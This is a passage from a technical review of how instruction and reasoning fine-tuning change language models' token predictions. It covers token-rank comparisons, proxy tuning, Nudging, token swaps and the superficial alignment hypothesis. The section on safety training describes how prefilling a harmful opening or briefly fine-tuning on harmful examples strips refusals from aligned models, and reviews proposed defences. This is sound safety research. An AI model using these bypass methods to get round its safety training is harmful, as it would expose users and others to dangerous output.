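4. Label the position unshifted if the rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is below third.

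The aligned model writes an answer first, and the base model then predicts each next token of that answer without generating any text of its own.

Suppose someone asks for the smallest breed of dog, and the aligned model answers "Thank you for asking! The smallest breed is the Chihuahua." With one token per word and invented ranks, the result might be:

| Token | Thank | you | for | asking | ! | The | smallest | breed | is | the | Chihuahua | . |
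|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank in base model | 35 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Two positions are shifted, two are marginal and eight are unshifted. A base model rarely responds to a question with thanks, so "Thank" ranks low, but "you" is the obvious next word after "Thank". After "The smallest breed is the", the base model ranks the right breed first because it learned that fact in pretraining. Lin and colleagues found that in a real answer about Chihuahuas from Llama-2-7B-chat, the breed's name, weight and length mostly fell on unshifted positions. Given only the opening "Thank you for asking! The", the base model could write a fluent answer itself.

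Across 1,000 instructions, Llama-2 7B ranked the chat model's token first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%, which leaves 7.8% shifted. The paper also gives a range of 5% to 7% for three pairs of 7B models: Llama-2 with its chat version, Llama-2 with Vicuna, and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct. That range doesn't quite match the 7.8%, though both are low. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, so the pattern doesn't depend on RLHF.

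The shifted tokens were mostly openings ("Hello", "Thank", "Great"), words that introduce a list ("Here", "including"), and words of caution or refusal ("However", "cannot", "sorry"). Another was "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", which chat models often use to begin a closing reminder.

The differences also shrank as the answer went on. The KL divergence between the two models fell, and the base model's probability for the aligned model's token rose, in places almost to 1. That token's average rank in the base model's predictions was better than fifth soon after the fifth token of the answer. Some of this decline is expected, because a longer answer gives the base model more text to pick up the style from.

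These percentages make the two models look more alike than their answers would be. In a 200-token answer, a rate of 77.7% leaves about 45 positions where the base model's first choice differs. If the base model wrote alone with greedy decoding, it would depart from the aligned answer at the first of these positions, and everything after that could be different. Splitting words into pieces also raises the agreement, because "Rem" counts as a shifted token but the rest of "Remember" is then easy to predict. A token can also keep its rank when its probability changes. If fine-tuning lowers a token's probability from 0.9 to 0.4, the token may still rank first, but sampling would pick it less than half the time.

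### Which words the logit shift promotes

Liu and colleagues studied the same question using proxy tuning, comparing Llama-2 13B with and without steering by the 7B chat pair. At each position, they took the steered model's top token and subtracted its unsteered probability from its steered probability.

On GSM8K, Liu and colleagues separated the two sides of each equation in the worked solutions. The model has to decide what to calculate on the left side, while the right side has only one correct result. Steering raised the chosen token's probability by an average of 0.131 on the left and 0.056 on the right, a statistically significant difference. They conclude that steering contributes more to setting up the reasoning than to stating facts.

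At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. After "16 − 3 =", a 13B base model probably already gives "13" a high probability. If that probability is 0.95, steering can add at most 0.05. The left side of an equation has more reasonable continuations, so probabilities there have more room to increase. The measurement shows where steering changes the text most, but a small increase on the right side doesn't mean that the small pair can't help with arithmetic.

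The ten words whose probability rose most on TruthfulQA include "There" (most often in "There is no scientific"), "common" ("is a common myth"), "provide" ("I cannot provide"), "several" ("depending on several factors"), "Here", "Additionally" and "While". These words are used to dispute a question's premise, decline to answer or organise a reply.

However, the list favours such words because it includes only words that occur at least 100 times in the answers, and TruthfulQA's questions cover many subjects. A name or date that determines whether a single answer is correct could not qualify, no matter how much steering promoted it. Some of the caution may also come from the small chat model's system message. The phrase "is a common myth" changes what an answer claims to be true, so it isn't purely a matter of style.

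### Supplying words only where the base model is unsure

If alignment matters at only a few positions, it should be possible to correct a base model only at those positions. Fei and colleagues test this with Nudging, a method that combines a large base model with a small aligned one.

The method must find, without using a large aligned model, the positions where the base and aligned models would differ. Fei and colleagues applied the rank procedure to large models and found that the base model's low confidence is a good predictor of these differences. When Llama-2 70B answered GSM8K questions and gave its top token a probability below 0.1, it differed from its chat version over 90% of the time. Only 11% of all positions had a top-token probability below 0.5, but they included more than 80% of the positions where the base and aligned models differed.

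They also checked whether a small aligned model could supply suitable tokens at the shifted positions by counting how often the large aligned model's choice was among the small one's top three. This happened 65% to 83% of the time for Llama-2, depending on the task, but only 38% to 47% of the time for OLMo.

The resulting rule is short:

1. The large base model writes until the probability of its top token falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
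2. The small aligned model continues the text, and the program keeps only its first word.
3. The base model resumes from there.
4. If the small model's continuation ends the answer within a few tokens, the program keeps all of it and stops.

Since the models exchange whole words, they don't need the same vocabulary. About 10% of the final tokens came from the small model in most tests, and only 5% for Gemma-2. These are average scores on 11 tests of reasoning and knowledge, in per cent:

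| Family (large and small model) | Large base | Small aligned | Proxy tuning | Nudging | Large aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70B and 7B) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 53.2 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| Gemma-2 (27B and 2B) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 61.2 | 70.3 | 74.4 |
| OLMo (7B and 1B) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 36.3 | 40.8 | 39.2 |

The proxy tuning scores come from samples of 200 questions per test, on which Nudging scored 58.0, 70.9 and 42.0. A likely reason for Nudging's lead is that proxy tuning applies the small pair's shift at every token, including those where the large base model was right and confident, while Nudging leaves those tokens unchanged. Nudging also adds little running time, since Llama-2 70B kept 87% of its normal speed with caching.

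Nudged base models sometimes beat the large aligned models because the aligned models fail in odd ways. One test describes people who flip a coin or leave it alone and asks which side ends up on top. The large Llama-2 and Gemma-2 chat models tended to reply that the chance was 50%. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 38.3% as a result, while the nudged base model scored 57.4%. Another test asks for the last letters of several words. Gemma-2's large base model scored 6.7% and its small aligned model 4.7%, but together they reached 86.0%, so the base model evidently had the ability but needed the right start.

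A few inserted words can change nearly everything that follows them. In one example, Llama-2 70B had to work out how many of 43 children failed to make a basketball team that called back 26. Alone, it immediately answered 21. With "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's" inserted by a small chat model, it worked through the steps and reached the correct answer, 17. The inserted words contain no arithmetic, but they made the model reason before answering. The OLMo results suggest that the exact wording matters less than the cue, since Nudging worked well there even though the small and large aligned models often preferred different tokens.

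The rule can't correct a base model that is confidently wrong. Fei and colleagues also leave open whether a few inserted words are enough for instructions with many parts, or for models tuned for much more than following instructions, such as long reasoning.

### Reasoning training changes words throughout the answer

Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, applied the token comparison to answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They had three 1.5B-parameter models predict each next token: a base model, an instruction-tuned model, and R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They counted every position where the first choices differed, so their rates are comparable to the 22.3% of positions where the first choices differed in Llama-2, rather than to the 5–7% classed as shifted.

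The instruction-tuned model's disagreement with the base model fell as the answer grew longer and stayed low, much as it had for Llama-2. The large reasoning model's disagreement with the two models that had no reasoning training fell to about 20%, then climbed back to about 30% and stayed there. Most of this disagreement occurred at the beginning of sentences, where the rate was about 40% before dropping to about 15% within several tokens. The models typically disagreed on words such as "wait", "perhaps", "maybe" and "alternatively". A reasoning model keeps reaching points where it could continue, check a result or try something else, and its training affects each choice.

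The models in this comparison differ in reasoning training as well as twentyfold in size. But R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B is just as small, and it disagreed little with the 32B model from the beginning, so size alone can't explain the rebound. ThinkLogit uses this same small model as its guide. It has evidently learned to begin sentences much as the 32B model does, which helps explain why it can steer a large model. ThinkLogit still falls well short of direct fine-tuning, so good cues in the right places aren't enough on their own.

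The R1-Distill models learned from another model's written solutions. Reinforcement learning seems to change far fewer tokens than this kind of training. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses both methods to teach models step-by-step reasoning derived from computer programs, with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same problem, as the form of reinforcement learning. The paper then applies the rank procedure to the results.

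| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted | Typical shifted words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% | requested, allowed, sequence, algorithm, grid |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% | count, sum, configuration, operation, determined |

The "base" models in this table could already follow instructions, so the percentages show the effect of the extra training, not of turning a purely pretrained model into an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning ran for about 1,500 steps, while reinforcement learning ran for 190 at a fifth of the learning rate, and some of the contrast between them must come from that difference. Still, the smaller change from reinforcement learning was at least as useful. For Qwen3-8B, the average score on general reasoning rose from 60.2% to 61.7% with supervised fine-tuning and to 63.8% with reinforcement learning.

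The paper takes the two word lists as evidence that supervised fine-tuning teaches phrasing while reinforcement learning adjusts the reasoning itself. This evidence is weak because "count" and "sum" are also ordinary words for this kind of problem, and a word list can't show what role each word played in a solution.

### Swapping tokens between a base model and its reasoning version

*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, tests more directly whether the few changed tokens matter. It compares Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning. SimpleRL used a cautious recipe, while DAPO allowed larger changes and had no KL penalty. The researchers measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of about 0.69. On answers to AIME 2024, the divergence was close to zero at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more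 than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions.

The researchers then let one model write and, wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold, had the other model choose the token. The counts below leave out swaps in which both models picked the same token:

| Writing model | Model choosing the swapped tokens | Swapped tokens per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
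|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping SimpleRL's tokens into the base model gives stronger evidence than the reverse swap. A threefold or fivefold rise in accuracy is much harder to get by accident than a fall, because a few bad tokens could spoil almost any long solution. On AIME 2025, swapping in 13 SimpleRL tokens per answer raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above SimpleRL's own 12.7%. Accuracy rose gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, so the benefit came from many token choices rather than a single one.

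As with Nudging, the percentages understate how much help the base model received. The trained model had to read the whole text and make a prediction at every position to find where to swap tokens and to choose the replacements. The experiment locates the effect of training, but it doesn't show that 38 tokens' worth of information would be enough to reproduce it.

Reinforcement learning mostly promoted tokens that were already likely under the base model. Even at positions with high divergence, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 90% of the time for SimpleRL and over 80% for DAPO. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds the same pattern when the base model writes the answer instead. The trained model's preferred token at each position had an average rank of 2.1 to 2.4 in the base model and was almost always in the top five.

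That paper also reports that the changes occur exactly where the base model is uncertain, which would make them easy to find with Nudging's rule. The DAPO results don't fully support this, because DAPO also overturned predictions the base model had been confident about, and a rule based on uncertainty would miss those. How well the rule works for reasoning therefore probably depends on how much the training changed the model.

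### Safety training and the first few tokens

Refusal phrases contain some of the most frequently shifted tokens, and they usually come at the start of a reply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) tested this with 330 harmful instructions in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-chat began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma's 7B chat model began with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

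They then gave base models, which have had no safety training, the beginning of a refusal and let them continue. GPT-4 judged how many of the replies were harmful:

| Opening supplied | Llama-2 7B base | Gemma 7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A model learns from pretraining text that detailed instructions rarely follow an apology and a refusal, so a base model looks nearly as safe as an aligned one if its response begins with a few words of refusal. Safety training can therefore succeed on ordinary tests by changing little more than the opening of a response.

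To see whether it does, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between aligned and base models along harmful answers written by a third model. The third model's text is important because an aligned model never reaches the middle of a harmful answer in its own refusals, so the rank procedure couldn't show how it would behave there. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. When the researchers started the aligned models' replies with increasingly long portions of a harmful answer, the share of harmful completions rose from near zero to over 50%.

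The usual training methods provide little training signal beyond the first few tokens of an answer. People who write example answers don't start with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets little practice in recovering from one. The shallow change is also easy to undo. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, the rate of harmful answers from Llama-2-7B-chat rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions for the first few tokens changed the most.

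A large base model steered by a small chat pair should have the same weakness, since all of its safety training comes from the pair's logit shift. If that shift is large only at the start of a response, it will do little to stop a harmful answer that has already begun.

Qi and colleagues propose training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into a refusal. In their experiments, this increased the divergence from the base model at later positions and often made the model more resistant to attacks. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result with a staged form of preference training. The paper measured how strongly training suppressed each token of 200 unsafe answers. Averaged over three models, total suppression was about three times as high with staged training as with standard DPO. Between positions 20 and 100, where shallow training normally has little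 effect, average suppression was 9.0 with staged training and 3.3 with standard DPO. The staged training also made the models more resistant to attacks that supply the start of the answer.

An aligned model may carry information about harm that its next-token probabilities don't show, even when its later predictions look like its base model's. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer and reads the model's internal activations at those tokens. A simple classifier can use these activations to tell harmful from harmless answers, and the separation becomes clearer further into the answer. The signal is much weaker at the answer's ordinary tokens, the only ones that the rank procedure and the KL measurements compare.

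## What the evidence says about what alignment changes

Base and tuned models agree on most tokens, and a small model's fine-tuning can steer a much larger model. Both findings suggest that fine-tuning changes a model less than its behaviour implies. *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model could continue a question as a forum thread, an exam paper or a conversation. On this view, fine-tuning mainly makes it continue with a helpful reply.

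LIMA, the model built to test this idea, is a 65B LLaMA model fine-tuned on only 1,000 prompts and answers, without reinforcement learning. Human judges compared its answers to 300 new prompts with those of other models. They preferred LIMA's answer or had no preference in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and 65% with DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF. LIMA also did better than a model of the same size trained on 52,000 examples.

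The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that a few examples are enough to align a model, but success with a few examples doesn't prove it, because brief training might still teach the model something important. It might also leave something important out. Only 13 of LIMA's training examples dealt with toxic or malicious requests. The model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent.

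Lin and colleagues regard their token comparison as direct evidence for the hypothesis because most of the tokens that changed were stylistic. They also tried to align base models with only a prompt, made up of a system message and three fixed examples written in the style of a chat assistant. With this prompt, the base Mistral-7B and Llama-2 70B models scored at least as well as their tuned versions on 1,000 instructions.

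Logit arithmetic also seems to support the superficial alignment hypothesis. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes three arguments for the hypothesis: a few examples are enough to adapt a model, changing a few weights is enough, and a model can be adapted without changing any weights. Proxy tuning fits the last argument, since it leaves the large model's weights frozen and still delivers most of the benefit of chat training. If a tuned and an untuned 7B model can together supply the change, that suggests, though it doesn't prove, that the 70B model already had the ability and the change was a simple one.

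### What a count of changed tokens leaves out

In the token comparison, the base model only continues the aligned model's text, which already determines how the answer opens, what plan it follows and whether there is an answer at all. High agreement is therefore good evidence that the base model has learned facts such as the smallest breed of dog, but much weaker evidence that it could have produced the answer by itself.

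Suppose the two models' first choices differ at 22% of positions, and that each position is independent of the others. A base model writing alone with greedy decoding would then depart from the aligned answer after four or five tokens on average (1 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 4.5). Its chance of following the answer for 20 tokens would be 0.78²⁰, or less than 1%. The real differences cluster near the start, so the first departure would usually come sooner. Some departures would be harmless synonyms, but others would begin a forum page instead of a reply.

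A count also weights every token equally, but Qi and colleagues showed that the first few tokens can determine whether a model refuses a harmful request.

Some of the changed tokens also carry content. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) lists the differences between a Llama-2 model and its chat version in an answer about the price of some pastries. Most are words such as "To" and "There", but one is a digit. After the sum 204 + 160 + 330, the base model would have started the total with an 8. The chat model wrote a 6 and reached the correct answer, 694. A list of frequently shifted words would not capture this change, because the relevant digit varies from problem to problem.

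### What successful transfer proves

A logit shift transfers well when fine-tuning would have changed both models' scores in similar ways, whether that change is shallow or deep. For example, if the small and large base models are the same model, the arithmetic at a strength of 1 reproduces the tuned model exactly, whether fine-tuning taught it a polite greeting or a new language. Successful transfer therefore shows how much of the change is common to both sizes, but it doesn't show how deep the change is.

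Some published transfers clearly carried over more than a style of answering. The pair of models that steered GPT-3.5 added knowledge of recent events, and the CodeLlama pair transferred some of what CodeLlama had learned from its long training on code.

A shortfall is also ambiguous, as it was in the EFT experiments, because the arithmetic can distort even a change that both models learned equally well. Suppose fine-tuning teaches both models to open a reply with "Sure" 90% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the small model did so 10% of the time and the large one 30%. Fine-tuning multiplied the small model's odds by 81, and applying the same factor to the large model's odds gives the steered model a probability of 97%, which is higher than the 90% that fine-tuning the large model directly would produce.

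In a family such as Llama-2, where the large tuned model is public, one could partly separate these causes. One would first sample many complete answers from the large base model and weight each by the small pair's ratio for the whole answer. If the weighted answers are as good as the directly tuned model's, the loss came from normalising one token at a time. If they are worse, one would then check whether the small and large pairs' ratios rank the answers in the same order. If the order is the same but the strengths differ, this suggests a distortion that another α might correct. If the order differs, this suggests that the large model learned different preferences, although different starting points can also change the order. This test works only for tasks on which the large base model sometimes gives a good answer.

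### Attempts to divide the change

Chen and colleagues tried to measure the superficial part of alignment directly. They define superficial knowledge as what a model can gain by restyling its tokens, without changing how it relates the words of a text to one another. To isolate this knowledge, they froze everything in the base model before the output layer, the matrix that turns the model's last internal representation into logits. They then trained an addition to this matrix to match the aligned model's next-token probabilities. The training could therefore change only how the model converts its last representation into logits.

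Changing the output layer eliminated toxic answers in every model and brought harmful answers down to the aligned model's level or close to it. The gains in mathematics and truthfulness were less complete. Each cell in the table gives the scores in per cent for the base model, the base model with a new output layer, and the aligned model:

| Model | GSM8K | Share of the gain | TruthfulQA | Share of the gain |
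|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 3.7, 14.0, 23.0 | 53% | 34, 66, 68 | 94% |
| Llama-2 13B | 6.6, 22.6, 32.4 | 62% | 23, 55, 71 | 67% |
| Mistral 7B | 22.4, 27.7, 44.0 | 25% | 33, 64, 75 | 74% |
| Qwen 3B | 63.8, 67.0, 72.3 | 38% | 40, 65, 74 | 74% |

The paper's main figures, 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness, are averages for the two Llama-2 models. The share in mathematics is much lower for Mistral and Qwen, and each TruthfulQA score comes from only 100 questions. In Llama-2, the new output layer made the base model's predictions almost identical to the aligned model's for roughly the first ten tokens of an answer, but the predictions still differed later in the answer.

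Whether such a change is superficial depends on the definition. Llama-2 7B's output layer has 131 million weights, enough to store far more than a few turns of phrase, and Chen and colleagues trained it on the same types of question they tested. But training only the output layer can miss simple changes elsewhere in the network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found it an inefficient way to improve Olmo3-7B's arithmetic, and they see no reason to limit superficial knowledge to what a linear layer can extract.

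A second experiment by Chen and colleagues bears directly on logit arithmetic. They trained a matrix *W* to predict the 7B pair's logit shift from the base model's own highest logits:

$$s_{\text{tuned}} - s_{\text{base}} \approx W\,\mathrm{top}_k(s_{\text{base}})$$

Here top*ₖ* keeps the *k* highest logits and sets the rest to zero. They then applied *W* to the logits of Llama-2 13B and added the predicted shift, so neither small model had to run. The rate of harmful answers fell from 80% to zero, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, which is 40% of the 13B chat model's gain. This part of the change is shallow in the sense that a fixed rule applied to the current logits can reproduce it. An ordinary logit shift can capture more of the change, because the small tuned model processes the whole text at every step.

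The same kind of matrix can restore safety training lost in further fine-tuning. After such fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful answers to 96% of harmful requests. Adding the learned shift reduced this to 8% and lowered the model's MMLU score by only one point. Although the safety training is superficial by Chen and colleagues' definition, it largely determined whether the model refused or complied.

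Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, challenge the claim that a few examples are enough. They fine-tuned base models from the Llama-2, Llama-3 and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following or questions that combine several facts. Accuracy kept rising with the number of examples, roughly as a power law. They used GPT-4o to classify the errors on mathematics and multi-fact questions. Formatting errors levelled off after about 100 examples, while reasoning errors continued to fall.

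They also trained one copy of Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the GSM8K test problems, and the GSM8K copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses to each problem, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the GSM8K copy's 0.24%. A preference test can evidently miss a threefold difference in accuracy. LIMA's main results came from preference tests, so this weakens the case for the hypothesis.

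Raghavendra and colleagues also conclude that fine-tuning on reasoning helps a model learn new facts, but their results support only the narrower claim that it teaches the model to use a fact it has just read. They used 100 news events from after Llama-3 8B's training data ended, with questions that required one further step, such as naming the father of the year's most-streamed artist. The base model answered 12% of these, and a version tuned on multi-step questions answered 27%. Training on the events raised the scores to 37% and 55%, so both models gained about the same amount. With the relevant event in the prompt instead, the scores were 34% and 71%, a much larger gain for the tuned model.

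Steady improvement with more examples might also mean that the extra examples draw out an existing ability more reliably. Vergara-Browne and colleagues avoid this question by measuring how much information a model needs to reach a given score. They define a task's complexity as the length of the shortest program that reaches the score with access to the model's weights. The program can contain a prompt, compressed training examples or a small update to the weights. The hypothesis then becomes that many complex tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

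Their measurements support this version. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B's accuracy on GSM8K to 72.2%, while none of the three pretrained models they tested exceeded 29.6% unaided. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4%, and much longer ones did little better. The rising curves that Raghavendra and colleagues found don't contradict this definition, because a higher score may need a longer program. But the definition sets no limit on how long a superficial program can be, and length doesn't measure importance, since an instruction to refuse every harmful request takes only a few dozen bytes.

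### Where tuned models settle on a token

In *The Convergence Gap*, Zhou (2026) looks for the change inside the network. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and one can compute a provisional next-token prediction from each layer. For six pairs of base and tuned models, Zhou measured the KL divergence between these provisional predictions and the same model's final one. The tuned models stayed further from their final predictions until later in the stack. The difference persisted when Zhou compared only positions where both models ended up about equally confident.

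Zhou then swapped MLPs, the network blocks that process each position's representation separately, between base and tuned models. Putting the tuned model's late MLPs into the base model increased the late divergence by 0.34, while putting in early or middle ones slightly reduced it. Putting the base model's MLPs into the tuned model lowered the tuned model's divergence by 0.10 for early MLPs, 0.23 for middle ones and 0.51 for late ones. Random changes of matching size in the late layers had almost no effect.

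Zhou also tested how the exchange affected full answers in one model, Gemma 3 4B. When the tuned model used the base model's late MLPs, a judge preferred the intact tuned model's answers to ordinary assistant prompts 94.7% of the time. Accuracy on a knowledge test fell only from 51.7% to 48.3%, and accuracy on reasoning questions rose from 85.0% to 92.5%. These results are consistent with late layers controlling the manner of answering more than knowledge or reasoning. But Zhou chose Gemma because its late MLPs had the largest effects, so other models may show a weaker separation.

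A change in late layers isn't necessarily superficial, because those layers can use everything that earlier layers have computed. Zhou also cautions that late MLPs are not a self-contained module for following instructions. Part of the gap comes from the prompt. When every model processed the same text, the gap was 1.18 with the tuned model's chat template and 0.55 without it. Logit shifts also include an effect of the prompt when the small models' prompts differ.

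### Does reasoning training add abilities?

Researchers disagree in the same way about reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Some think it draws out abilities the base model already has, and others think it creates new ones. Much of the argument for the first view comes from tests that give a model many attempts at each problem. According to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that base models catch up with their trained versions when both get enough attempts.

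Zhang and colleagues, who are not the developers of ThinkLogit, add evidence from swapped tokens. They let Qwen3-4B-Base write solutions to 120 AIME problems and consulted a version of the same model trained by reinforcement learning. Wherever the two models' first choices differed, the program used the trained model's token. They also tried weaker forms of help:

| Help given to the base model | Accuracy | Share of the gain |
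|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 0% |
| "Alright" as the first word | 13.2% | 35% |
| The same opening, then the base model's own first choice wherever the models disagreed | 14.7% | 51% |
| The trained model's first choice wherever the models disagreed | 18.4% | 90.5% |
| Trained model alone | 19.3% | 100% |

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens. The base model wrote the rest, so it must already have been able to carry out most of the individual steps. This is strong evidence for the first view, but the few borrowed tokens nearly doubled the average length of the solutions, from 3,248 to 6,217 tokens. The fixed rules that Zhang and colleagues tried for inserting words such as "Wait" did not reproduce the benefit of the later swaps, so training evidently taught the model where to check its work.

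Sharpening the base model's preferences doesn't appear to explain the benefit either. Zhang and colleagues also sampled solutions in proportion to the fourth power of their probability under the base model, which makes already likely solutions much more common. This didn't consistently improve the AIME scores of two Qwen models. The test is not conclusive, because the sampling method had trouble with long solutions, and 22.4% of them ended without a final answer, compared with 12.2% under ordinary sampling.

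Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction following, because reasoning models keep diverging from ordinary models throughout a long answer. But they built a system in which a reasoning model writes the first few tokens of some or all sentences and a weaker model usually finishes them. The system kept 86% to 100% of the reasoning model's performance on four benchmarks, so differences can recur throughout an answer but be concentrated in a small share of its tokens.

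Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that training can give a model new abilities by making it more reliable at steps it could already do. If a problem has five steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time, it solves the whole problem about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). If training raises the accuracy of each step to 70%, the model solves the problem about 17% of the time.

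To test this, they trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on single operations in four unusual algebraic systems, one of which follows the rules of a Rubik's Cube. They tested the models on problems with two to five operations. The trained models could solve some problems that the base models had failed in every attempt, although the training included no multi-step problems. The product of a model's accuracies on the separate steps predicted its accuracy on whole problems well, with correlations from 0.69 to 0.96. On some other problems, the trained models did worse than the base models.

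Much of the dispute depends on what counts as having an ability. Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if its chance of success in one attempt is below about 2.3%, a limit they derive from seeing no success in 128 attempts. A model with a 0.2% chance falls below that limit, but in 1,000 attempts it would have about an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who judges ability by many attempts would say it could solve the problem all along.

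Unequal gains can also explain why base models catch up over many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of two problems, and training changes the chances to 90% and 0.1%. Average accuracy on one attempt rises from 10% to 45%. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would usually solve only one. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the base model with borrowed tokens solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Training had made the model more accurate on a single attempt, but had removed some of the variety that helps it solve problems over many attempts.

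Logit arithmetic can show that a large model has skills it doesn't use unaided. In ThinkLogit, for example, the large target model and the small guide usually did better together than either did alone. The gain over the guide must come from the large model. The gain over the large model must come either from better use of its own skills or from something the guide added, and the result can't separate the two because the guide affects every token.

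ThinkLogit closed only part of the gap to direct fine-tuning, and the remaining gap is even harder to interpret. It could come from an ability that the directly tuned model learned from its training examples, an ability that the large base model already had but the small guide couldn't draw out, or an error in the approximation. Researchers could learn more by giving the large base model and the small tuned model several hundred attempts at each problem, then steering the large model on the problems that neither solved. If the steered model solved some of these, they would still have to test the individual steps separately, as Wang and colleagues did, to find out whether steering had supplied a new step or made familiar ones more reliable.
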